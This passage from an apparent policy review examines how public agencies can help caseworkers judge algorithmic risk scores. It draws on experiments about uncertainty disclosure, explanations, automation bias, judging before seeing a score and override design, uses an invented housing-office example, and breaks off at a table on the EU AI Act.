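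The researchers varied at random which answers began with a hedge, so participants could learn little or nothing from the hedges about which answers were wrong. Accuracy probably rose because they could find errors another way, by opening the linked sources and consulting other material. A caseworker who can phone a landlord or open a case file might do the same, but one with no time to check would get only a reason to hesitate from a hedge on every screen.

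### Volunteers and practitioners

The best evidence for case-level disclosure comes from studies of students, and much of the rest comes from studies of online volunteers. These participants did short tasks with clear right answers and were not responsible for a real person. Practitioners can apply more knowledge to an uncertain case, which should make disclosure more useful to them, but they also have more reasons to disregard it, such as a heavy caseload or fear of blame.

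The field studies described earlier provide some discouraging evidence about practitioners. The Swiss employment system of 2005 disclosed the precision of each prediction but had no detectable influence on caseworkers' choices. In Douglas County, the child-protection teams did not discuss the percentages on their screens.

Neither study randomised the uncertainty information, so neither shows whether staff would have used the estimates differently without it. An agency could test this by showing every caseworker the same scores and adding the chance of being above the cut-off to a random half of them. If the added information worked, caseworkers would check and override more often near the cut-off and less often far from it. If they overrode more often everywhere, they would be treating the information as a general warning.

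## Explaining how the model was built and where it fails

An agency can also tell its staff which facts a model uses, or describe the kinds of cases where it tends to fail. This may be more useful than a margin of error to a caseworker who has information the model may lack. In the invented housing office, a caseworker told that the score of 68 could be off by 16 points either way would still have to work out whether it already reflects the family's Friday deadline.

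### Splitting the difference

Suppose a city's model forecasts demand for 100 shelter beds next week, and the shelter manager's own guess is 110. The manager knows that a charity is about to close a hostel, which will raise demand by 30 beds, and the model has no data on closures. The best forecast is 130, the model's 100 plus the 30 it leaves out. A manager who averages the two forecasts gets 105.

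The manager's 110 already allows for the closure. Without it, the manager would have guessed 80, which is 20 too low, because the model is better at judging the effects of the season and the weather. (For simplicity, assume the model is exactly right about everything except the closure.) The average therefore includes half of the manager's mistake and only half of the effect of the closure:

100 + ½(−20) + ½(30) = 105

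The table compares this with an ordinary week.

| | Ordinary week | Week of the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 80 | 110 |
| Average of the two | 90 | 105 |
| Best forecast | 100 | 130 |

In the ordinary week, the manager has nothing to add and should keep the model's forecast, but averaging makes it 10 too low. In the week of the closure, the manager should change the model's forecast by a large amount, but averaging leaves it 25 too low.

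Changing how much a manager trusts the model does not solve the problem. A manager who gives their own forecast a weight of only a quarter gets a better forecast in the ordinary week (95) but a worse one in the week of the closure (102.5). No weighted average of 100 and 110 can produce the best forecast, 130, because it lies outside their range. Reaching it would require a weight of −2 on the weight-of-advice measure.

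Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the term "naïve advice-weighting" for people's habit of averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time, whether or not they know something valuable. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average in this way, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

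Averaging two forecasts based on the same facts is sensible because their errors partly cancel out. It fails when one forecaster has a fact that the other lacks. A practitioner who averages their own forecast with the model's can then follow the model too closely in some cases and depart from it too far in others. These errors can offset each other, so an agency that measured only average reliance might see nothing wrong.

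### Listing the inputs

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency by telling participants which variables the algorithm used. This reduced prediction error by 25%. Participants became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and by how much, even though they could not see how it combined the variables. An agency could therefore publish a useful list of inputs without revealing a supplier's code or expecting caseworkers to understand it.

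In the shelter example, a manager who doesn't know whether the model includes closures risks counting the closure twice by adding 30 beds. If there is a 50% chance that the model already includes it, the manager should add only half of the 30, which makes the best forecast 115. Some timid adjustments may therefore be a reasonable response to not knowing what the model includes. With a list of inputs, the manager would know whether to add all 30 beds or none.

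Describing the training data would probably be less useful. A manager who hears that a model learned from ten years of records has a reason to think well of it in general, but can't tell from that whether it accounts for next week's closure.

The third experiment was designed to move people away from averaging altogether by getting them to use only their private information when they departed from the algorithm. This reduced prediction error by 34%. The 25% and 34% figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the additional step.

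*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the same approach with a mathematical model and experiments on students and online workers. It compares asking people for their own forecast with asking them how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information only they have. Asking for the adjustment gives more accurate results when people are inconsistent in how they use the information the algorithm already has. In the shelter example, it yields the 30 beds and leaves out the manager's mistaken view of ordinary demand. The advantage shrinks when people also judge their private information inconsistently. If the manager might estimate the effect of the same closure at 10 beds one day and 60 the next, the adjustment will be unreliable too.

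Caseworkers have serious difficulty adjusting the score for something it leaves out, such as a Friday deadline. They can see from a list of inputs that the deadline is missing, but not how much to change the score. The manager can count the beds in the hostel, but nobody has worked out how many points of need the deadline is worth.

A list of the model's variables can also lead caseworkers to think the model misses a fact that it partly captures. Suppose the housing model has no variable for domestic violence but does count hospital visits. If violence has sent an applicant to the hospital several times, those visits have already raised the score, so a caseworker who adds the full effect of the violence will count part of it twice.

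Most of this evidence comes from forecasting tasks with a numerical answer. Workers in the Colorado child-protection trial knew what their model left out and used its scores well, but the trial did not test whether that knowledge helped. An agency also has to get its staff to read the list of limitations. Several workers in Douglas County had not read their training materials.

### Describing where the model fails

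Even with a full list of the model's inputs, a caseworker may not realise that it does badly for certain groups, such as people who have recently moved to the area. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, proposed giving users "behavior descriptions", which state how an AI system performs on a particular type of case. One of their examples is a notice that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Unlike an explanation of a single output, a behavior description does not try to justify that output.

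The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged 30 items, either spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI system that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and some had the same system with behaviour descriptions. Ten of the 30 items came from two groups on which the AI was much less accurate than usual. For those ten, participants with behaviour descriptions saw the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

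The descriptions could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items that carried a description and relied on the AI more for the other items. This is better than the uniform shift in trust that a general error rate tends to produce. Whether the descriptions helped depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI might be wrong. For example, someone who can't tell two species of bird apart gains little from learning that the AI confuses them.

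The extra reliance on the model for the other items is useful only if the list of failures is reasonably complete. If the housing office warns its staff about recent arrivals but has not discovered that the model also underestimates care leavers, caseworkers may trust the estimates for care leavers because there is no warning. The descriptions also appeared beside the relevant items, so participants did not have to remember them. A caseworker who read a list of failures in March may not recall it when a matching household applies in November.

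Cabrera and colleagues found no significant effect on how much participants trusted the AI or how helpful they thought it was. Staff opinions may therefore be a poor guide to whether a disclosure works. The researchers also explain why developers might describe known failures instead of fixing them immediately. Fixes may require data that is expensive or hard to obtain, and they can create new problems. A description can help in the meantime, although an agency could use it as an excuse to leave a bad model alone.

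Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried to automate such warnings. They used census data to train a model that predicted whether a Californian earned more than $80,000, and then trained a decision tree to predict when the first model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, so the system could report how accurate the first model had been for similar people. For one person, the system might show 82.5% next to the model's overall accuracy of 80%.

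Each of the 272 participants made 40 predictions after ten practice rounds and learned after each prediction whether it was right. The AI's suggestions were wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four in which the accuracy for similar people was below 80%, which gave a useful warning, and four in which it was above 80%, which was misleading. Another group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and the researchers selected cases in which this confidence and the accuracy for similar people were both high or both low. The table shows each group's average score and its odds of following the AI, relative to the group that saw only the AI's suggestion.

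| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a warning | Odds of following wrong advice with misleading reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
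| Suggestion and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

Showing the AI's accuracy for similar people roughly halved the odds of following wrong advice when the figure was a warning, but nearly doubled them when it was falsely reassuring. Across all eight wrong suggestions, over-reliance fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Most of the clear improvement came from people accepting more of the AI's correct suggestions.

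Behzad and colleagues suggest that conveying strengths and weaknesses helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence scores did. But the difference was not significant, and the group that saw confidence scores had the higher average score. Participants never learned what the similar people had in common, or why the model did poorly on them, because the researchers thought that showing the whole tree would overwhelm participants. The experiment therefore tested something close to a confidence score. A caseworker who reads "often too low for people who have recently moved here" can ask where the household used to live, whereas a figure of 65% doesn't tell them what to check.

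The housing office would not know in advance how many of its warnings were misleading. The tree in this experiment correctly judged whether the income model had made a mistake only 66% of the time, and the researchers could check it against known incomes. The office lacks outcomes for the households it houses, so it would probably find it harder to predict its model's failures.

### Explanations that persuade

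Many explanations give reasons for a particular recommendation, which can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student judged 15 real clinical cases before and after seeing advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students also saw reasons for the advice.

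Explanations raised the students' diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Students who saw explanations revised their judgements as if the AI were about 88% accurate when its advice was right, an overestimate of about 15 points, and about 79% accurate when it was wrong. They could therefore partly tell good advice from bad, but they overestimated the AI's accuracy in both cases.

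Because the AI was usually right, the explanations still did more good than harm:

(0.734 × 4.3) − (0.266 × 4.6) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The paper's net gain of 3.2 points includes the gains but not the losses. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would improve average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 52% of the time. But with an AI that was right 73.4% of the time, they would do net harm if the accuracy lost on wrong advice mattered more than about 2.6 times as much as the accuracy gained on right advice. A child-protection agency might well give the losses that much weight if the wrong advice was to ignore a report about a child in danger.

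Explanations had a much stronger effect on students who had been unsure of the diagnosis, raising their accuracy by 13.8 points when the AI was right and reducing it by 14.4 when it was wrong. This is worrying for agencies that hope explanations will help their newest staff. Students also underestimated how much the explanations would sway them, so asking caseworkers whether an explanation influenced them may not reveal that it did.

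The finding does not justify keeping a model's weaknesses secret. The explanations in this experiment listed symptoms that supported a diagnosis, whereas a list of omitted inputs gives no reason to accept the model's output. In the housing office, "Score 68 because of two shelter stays and a benefit sanction" is likely to persuade a caseworker, while "This score does not reflect where the household is living now" gives the caseworker something to check.

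Explaining why a model fails can still increase trust too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from an automated aid. At first, they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why an aid might err. That explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

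One possible reason is that people see an explained mistake as an exception. A caseworker who sees the housing model badly underestimate a household may lose faith in every score. If the office explains that the household's hospital does not share its records, the caseworker may decide that the other scores are fine. That conclusion is right only if missing hospital records are the model's main weakness. An office that explains why a failure happens should therefore also say how often it happens and how well the model performs elsewhere.

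People also judge models by how sophisticated they seem. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), participants forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecasts and then revised their own. Everyone received the same advice, but some learned that it came from a simple algorithm, some that it came from a complex one, and some learned nothing about the method. Participants used the advice less when the simple algorithm was explained to them and more when the complex one was. Those who thought an algorithm was too simple for the task used its advice much less, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect.

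In an earlier classroom exercise, Haubitz and colleagues found that about 95% of 450 students wanted to know how a decision algorithm worked. Students then chose which spare parts to stock with help from an algorithm that made the best possible recommendations. Those who were told how its simple method worked followed it less often and so made worse choices. The German unemployment model described above could face the same reaction, since a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did almost as well as a more complex model. An agency that explains a simple method should show how its results compare with those of a complex one.

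Showing how a model works may also have little effect. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Half of the conditions included graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and four other variables. The graphs did not significantly increase people's willingness to use the model, although letting people adjust its predictions did. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which transparency also had little effect on people's acceptance of hiring algorithms. But telling managers how well they themselves had chosen candidates raised the share who delegated the choice to the algorithm from 34% to 50%.

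These results conflict with the benefits of feature transparency less than they seem to. Participants in the bicycle experiment had the same six variables as the model, and those in the demand-forecasting experiment saw only each product's past sales. Neither group had private information to add, so learning what the model left out could not help them. The experiments are good evidence about whether explanations make people accept a model, but little evidence about practitioners who have information the model lacks.

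Too much detail can also be harmful. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which making a model's workings clearer overloaded people with information and made them worse at detecting its errors. By contrast, the *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a field experiment on loan applications, *The Power of Disagreement*, in which people and an algorithm together did better than either alone, whether or not the evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators helped most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and overrode them. Reasons may therefore help people who check them, but the medical students' results suggest that many people will not.

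### Hearing about failures and meeting them

An agency could let its staff experience the model's failures in training instead of only reading about them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with engineering students running a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they noticed.

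In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Among students who had only heard about possible failures, 80% missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. At the next unreported fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one failure as the second had learned from training. The groups had only about ten students each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first unreported fault was statistically significant.

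Training in which the aid missed faults did not protect students from following a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students then checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid failed to report.

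People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that has failed them, so training has to include both errors of omission and errors of commission. The housing office could give caseworkers one old file that scored 20 because records were missing, and another that scored 90 because of a merged file. The practice cases should also include accurate scores at about their usual frequency. If half the cases were failures, caseworkers might conclude that the model was wrong half the time.

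Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had also worked on the spacecraft experiments, in which training reduced some errors without eliminating them. The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means stopped altogether. The review's conclusion still suggests that relying on a training day as the only safeguard is risky. Students in the simulator could see the cabin's oxygen level fall, but the benefits of training may fade in a job where staff rarely discover that a score was wrong.

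### What to put on one page

The experiments suggest that a disclosure should concentrate on facts that could change a decision. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, limited to common or serious failures, and "actionable", meaning that users can tell whether and how to override the system. An office should therefore start with what the score predicts, then list the score's inputs and some important facts that it leaves out. For each known failure, the office should give the direction of the error and a check that the caseworker can make.

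The page should also explain how to use information the model lacks, because people who know that a fact is missing may still give it too little weight by averaging their own estimate with the model's. It should leave out the size of the training data and the name of the statistical method, which may affect how impressive the model seems but don't help anyone spot a mistake. If old training data causes a known problem, the office can describe the problem itself. A disclosure for the invented housing office might read as follows.

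> **Using the need score.** The score estimates a household's risk of returning to a shelter in the next 12 months if we do not house it, not how much a place would help. It uses only past shelter stays, hospital visits and benefit claims, up to the end of last month. It leaves out where the household is staying now, whether it is about to lose that place, and anything you learn in the interview. The score is often too low for recent arrivals because we have no records from other areas. Among households that scored below 40 and did not get a place last year, 30% of recent arrivals returned to a shelter, compared with 15% of the others. You should therefore ask where the household lived before and request its records. The score can be too high because the system sometimes merges the files of people with the same name, so you should check the dates of birth if the history does not match what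 the household tells you. The cut-off is 70. A household that scores 68 still has about a 40% chance of being above it in true need, and one that scores 60 has about an 11% chance. Extra checks should start near the cut-off, but you should check for the problems above at any score. If you know something the score leaves out, you should start from the score and decide how far that fact should move it, up or down, rather than average the score with your own overall rating. Facts already in the records should not be counted again. We have not found every weakness, so you should tell the data team if a score looks wrong for a reason not listed here.

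The figures for recent arrivals are invented, but the office could calculate real ones because they cover only households it turned away. The office should also show the relevant warning on screen when a recent arrival's file comes up, because the behaviour descriptions worked that way.

No experiment has tested this page, and the evidence behind it comes mostly from students and online participants. Its advice about private information would probably help most near the cut-off. For the family that scored 68, the caseworker only needs to know whether the Friday deadline is worth more than two points. If the family had scored 50, the deadline would have to be worth more than 20 points, and the caseworker would need a much better idea of its effect.

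If the household that would lose its place scored 72, that score also leaves out where the household is staying now, and it may be about to lose its room as well. A caseworker who adjusts only the score of the family they have interviewed assumes that the other household has no such problem.

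## Designing the decision process

A caseworker can read and accept the housing office's disclosure and still follow a wrong score, because there is no time to check it or because an override needs a supervisor's signature. Knowing more about the model removes neither obstacle, but an agency can change when caseworkers see a score, which cases they see it for, and how much trouble an override causes them. Researchers have tested several changes to the screen, mostly on online volunteers, but many of the organisational changes are supported only by reasoning.

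### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest change is to have the caseworker interview the family and record a need rating of 80 before opening the model's score of 68. The score cannot anchor a rating that the caseworker has already made, and the 12-point gap is a reason to look for a fact that the score or the rating leaves out. This adds a few minutes to each case, including those where the score and the rating agree.

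Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this order on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. The researchers scored each prediction as one minus the squared error, so a 30% estimate for a defendant who then complied scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

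| What people saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The case and the algorithm's estimate together | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The case, then the estimate after a first prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The case and the estimate, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who judged first did slightly but significantly better than people who saw the estimate straight away, though still worse than the algorithm. Some of the gain came from practice. The predictions they made before seeing each estimate were better than those of people who never saw one, apparently because they had learned from the estimates for earlier cases what a sensible prediction looked like. People also tended to depart from the estimate towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones, and judging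 first reduced this disparity from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

The benefit of judging first may disappear when the system's recommendation is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with testimony that pointed to guilt or innocence. In the third case, a fictitious AI system's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 gave the right verdict before they saw the assessment, but only 32 did afterwards. Another 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, and only ten adopted the system's wrong verdict. Among people who saw the assessment first, 37% ended with the right verdict, not much below the 43% of those who judged first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no significant difference in accuracy once both groups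 had seen the wrong advice.

An office that keeps only the final rating could therefore lose most of what it gained by asking for an earlier one. It could store both and send cases where they differ widely to another caseworker, who would read the file before seeing either rating. Agudo and colleagues similarly propose that the AI give a second opinion and that a separate person or committee settle disagreements. They did not test this, and in Skitka's flying task a second person made no significant difference to errors.

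Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think a problem through instead of accepting an answer out of habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, the benefit was greatest among people who enjoy effortful thought (a trait called "need for cognition"), and people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less.

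Forcing functions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. An agency cannot expect all its staff to enjoy it, especially at the end of a long day. Some will get round the step by entering the same provisional rating for every household, though the office could detect this in its logs.

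### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

If a bad recommendation can spoil a good first judgement, the software could sometimes withhold its recommendation. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed the data from Green and Chen's defendant task. In 66% of cases, people's first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's. When they were strictly more accurate, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final prediction worse 32% of the time.

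Noti and Chen trained a second model to predict whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first prediction, based on the case and both numbers. The software showed the estimate only when the second model predicted that it would help. In a new experiment, 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants, and the researchers counted any prediction above 30% as a rating of high risk.

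| What people saw after their first prediction | Average score | Safe defendants rated high-risk | Risky defendants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| The estimate in random cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| The estimate every time | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| The estimate when it seemed likely to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |

The second model made the right choice 74% of the time and showed the estimate in 37% of cases. People also responded more strongly to advice when it was rare, moving about 80% of the way to the estimate under selective advice, compared with 32% when they saw it every time. But rarity alone did not improve accuracy, since people who received advice at random did worse than those who always received it.

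Selective advice led to a serious increase in missed cases. About 326 in every 1,000 defendants broke the terms of their release. At that rate, selective advice would produce about 102 fewer false alarms per 1,000 defendants than constant advice, but miss about 31 more risky defendants. An agency that considers a missed case more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer constant advice, unless it can restore the balance by lowering the threshold for high risk.

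The housing office would struggle to copy this design. Training the second model requires knowing whether the caseworker or the score was closer to the truth, and the office never learns that for households it has housed. The office also cannot hide a score that already determines a household's place in the ranking. Caseworkers who knew the rule might treat a missing score as approval of their own rating, although the second model would often be wrong.

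Designers can also tailor recommendations to how people use them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked online participants to make 25 hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which reported such a result. Their method learns from the mistakes people make without help, so an agency would need to collect unaided decisions before it launched a score.

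### Highlighting facts instead of giving a score

A screen could show a few facts from the file instead of the score. For the family in the example, these might be "three hospital visits since August" and "benefit stopped last month". The caseworker can check both against the records and consider them alongside the Friday deadline, without guessing how much of the family's situation a score of 68 already reflects.

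Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, develop the theory of such displays and illustrate it with a simulation of 1,521 homes near Minneapolis. A simulated buyer estimated each home's value and other characteristics from the facts displayed. On a scale where the buyer's error was 1 with no facts, displaying the same ten facts for every home cut the error to 0.39, and displaying ten facts chosen separately for each home cut it to 0.16. Displaying all 43 facts cut it only to 0.24, because the buyer took every fact at face value and some weakly relevant ones made the estimates worse.

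These gains are probably larger than an agency could achieve, because the algorithm used each home's reported market value to choose which facts to show about it. The housing office does not know what will happen to a household when choosing which facts to show. The simulation also used a formula in place of a human buyer, so it is not evidence of how people would respond.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for readers who take the facts at face value and do not ask why the algorithm chose them. A display designed for readers who draw conclusions from what is missing can badly mislead everyone else. Highlighting also gives the office no common score for ranking 1,000 households. It may therefore be more useful for reviewing cases near the cut-off than for drawing up the list, though this is untested.

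### Sending uncertain cases to people

Agencies could also let the model decide the cases it is confident about and have staff decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared this with other procedures in a fact-checking experiment. About 2,000 online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the internet. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the statements without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. The best procedure sent a statement to a person when GPT-4o gave it between a 33% and a 69% chance of being true.

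| Procedure | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the work between people and the AI was more accurate than leaving all of it to either one, and it saved more than half of the human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added almost nothing, since a probability near 50% carries little information. When people had to judge every statement, a simple three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

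Compared with the AI, people did worst on the statements it was confident about, because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem almost entirely to this overconfidence rather than to distrust of the AI. They also estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of labour would barely beat full automation.

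That forecast applies to facts that anyone can look up. A model's confidence about a household reflects only what is in its records. If the family had scored 50, the model would be fairly confident that the family fell below the cut-off, and the Friday deadline would not change its confidence. Automating such cases would remove the interview in which the caseworker learns about the deadline. It could also be unlawful in the EU. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, although commentators dispute how well the prohibition works (Sele and Chugunova, 2024, *Putting a human in the loop*).

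The office could adapt the idea by varying the amount of review. It might spend ten minutes on a household that scores 20, an hour on one that scores 68, and an hour on a random sample of low scorers to look for households that were wrongly scored low. No experiment has tested this version, but a person would still take part in every decision, and most of the review time would go to the households whose ranking is least certain.

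### What an override costs the caseworker

Some courts treat a risk assessment's result as the default and require judges to justify departing from it. Like the unequal blame described earlier, a form required only for overrides makes caseworkers wait for stronger evidence before they act on a doubt. Asking for a short reason whether they follow or override the result would remove the difference. At two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 households would take about 33 hours, so an office might ask for them only when a household is within ten points of the cut-off.

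The case for equal paperwork rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The nearest experiments tested defaults that people could change with a click or two, and these defaults had little influence. Green and Chen's participants were about as accurate when the form already contained the algorithm's estimate as when the estimate appeared beside the case. Sele and Chugunova also filled in the recommendation in advance, and participants changed it 63% of the time. Allegheny requires a supervisor's signature for some overrides, which is a bigger obstacle than a click, but neither experiment tested anything like it.

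A burdensome override form may also lead caseworkers to use their discretion where it is harder to see. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a police department and a criminal court in which algorithmic tools tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the organisation. A caseworker who wants to avoid the form might instead change a doubtful answer on the intake questionnaire to raise the score, and the log would then record agreement with the algorithm.

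Caseworkers should be able to lower a household's score as well as raise it, unlike the Spanish officers who apparently can only raise a VioGén risk level. Upward-only overrides make sense when missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm and the agency can find extra protection for everyone it moves up. But the housing office has a fixed number of places, so if one caseworker raises ten scores and a colleague raises none, the colleague's households lose places without anyone having decided that they need them less. Downward overrides would also let staff correct a score inflated by a merged file. This argument, too, is based on the limited number of places and has not been tested.

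More discretion can increase or reduce discrimination. According to Lee and colleagues, child-protection screeners in Allegheny narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children they investigated to 9%, compared with the 20% the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, judges' overrides of the bail default widened racial disparities in detention. An office should therefore compare overrides in both directions across groups.

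Overrides can also reveal a policy that the model leaves out. In Virginia, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. If most of an office's overrides share the same reason, managers can decide openly whether to make it a rule.

### Time, feedback and audits

Staff need time to check a score, but making each check quicker may matter as much as adding hours. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This supports giving the housing office's staff a button that opens the original shelter record beside the score.

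Outcome feedback produced the worst results of any form of help in Green and Chen's experiment, although it seems an obvious way to teach staff when to trust a score. Participants who were told the outcome after each case did no better in the defendant task than people without an algorithm. They matched the algorithm's estimate 43% of the time on the first case but only 26% of the time on average after that, when they also made more predictions of 0% or 100%. They seem to have concluded that because defendants either comply or don't, good predictions should be equally definite.

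An office could avoid this by reporting outcomes in batches. If a household with a 30% chance of returning to a shelter does not return, the caseworker learns almost nothing about the estimate. If 12 of 20 such households return, the estimates were probably too low. Batches might teach caseworkers more than single outcomes, but Green and Chen did not test them. The batches would also cover only the households that the office turned away.

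Seeded audits would avoid the problem of missing outcomes. The office would add files with known errors, such as a score of 90 that comes from two people's merged records, to the caseworkers' queue and count how many errors they caught. It should use copies of closed cases so that no real household loses a place. It should also add closed cases whose scores it has verified, because caseworkers who reject every score would catch every planted error.

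Such an audit needs enough files to give a precise estimate. If caseworkers follow 14 of 20 wrong scores, their over-reliance rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 200 files and the same rate, the margin falls to about 6 points. The result applies only to the kinds of error the office planted, and staff who expect an audit may check more carefully than usual. The case for seeded audits is based on reasoning, with some indirect support from the training results in the spacecraft simulator.

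### The objection that human review fails

All of these measures depend on a person being able to tell a bad estimate from a good one. Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting an estimate in each of two tasks, and their results cast doubt on this ability. In just one of the ten combinations, people relied more on the algorithm when its estimates were better. In three they relied on it less, and in the other six there was no clear relationship. People could not judge their own accuracy either, and in two of the combinations the more confident participants did worse.

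Sele and Chugunova found a similar failure among 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich. The participants predicted American pupils' percentile ranks in a mathematics test, using recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The 184 who could change the recommendations were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly more than the 17.4 for those who had to accept them. They changed 64% of the better recommendations but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones.

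These results are damaging for any agency that relies on human review to catch a model's serious errors. But the participants in both experiments had almost no information that the model lacked. Sele and Chugunova's students saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used. When a pupil with an unpromising profile did brilliantly, the students could not have known from the profile that the recommendation was badly wrong. The experiments are strong evidence that people cannot improve a model's estimate by reviewing the same inputs, but much weaker evidence about a caseworker who has met the family, or a child-protection screener who can open the records behind a faulty score.

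Agencies can use this distinction to decide where review is worth paying for. If the reviewer has no independent information, no time to look for any or no authority to act on it, the agency would do better to spend the money on the model or on more places. Review may still make a system more acceptable. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose the algorithm over another person 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer and 73% when they could change it. But an agency that keeps review for this reason should not also claim that it catches errors.

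### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include many of the tools in this field, such as systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and systems that police use to estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the agency that uses it.

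| Duty | Who has it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
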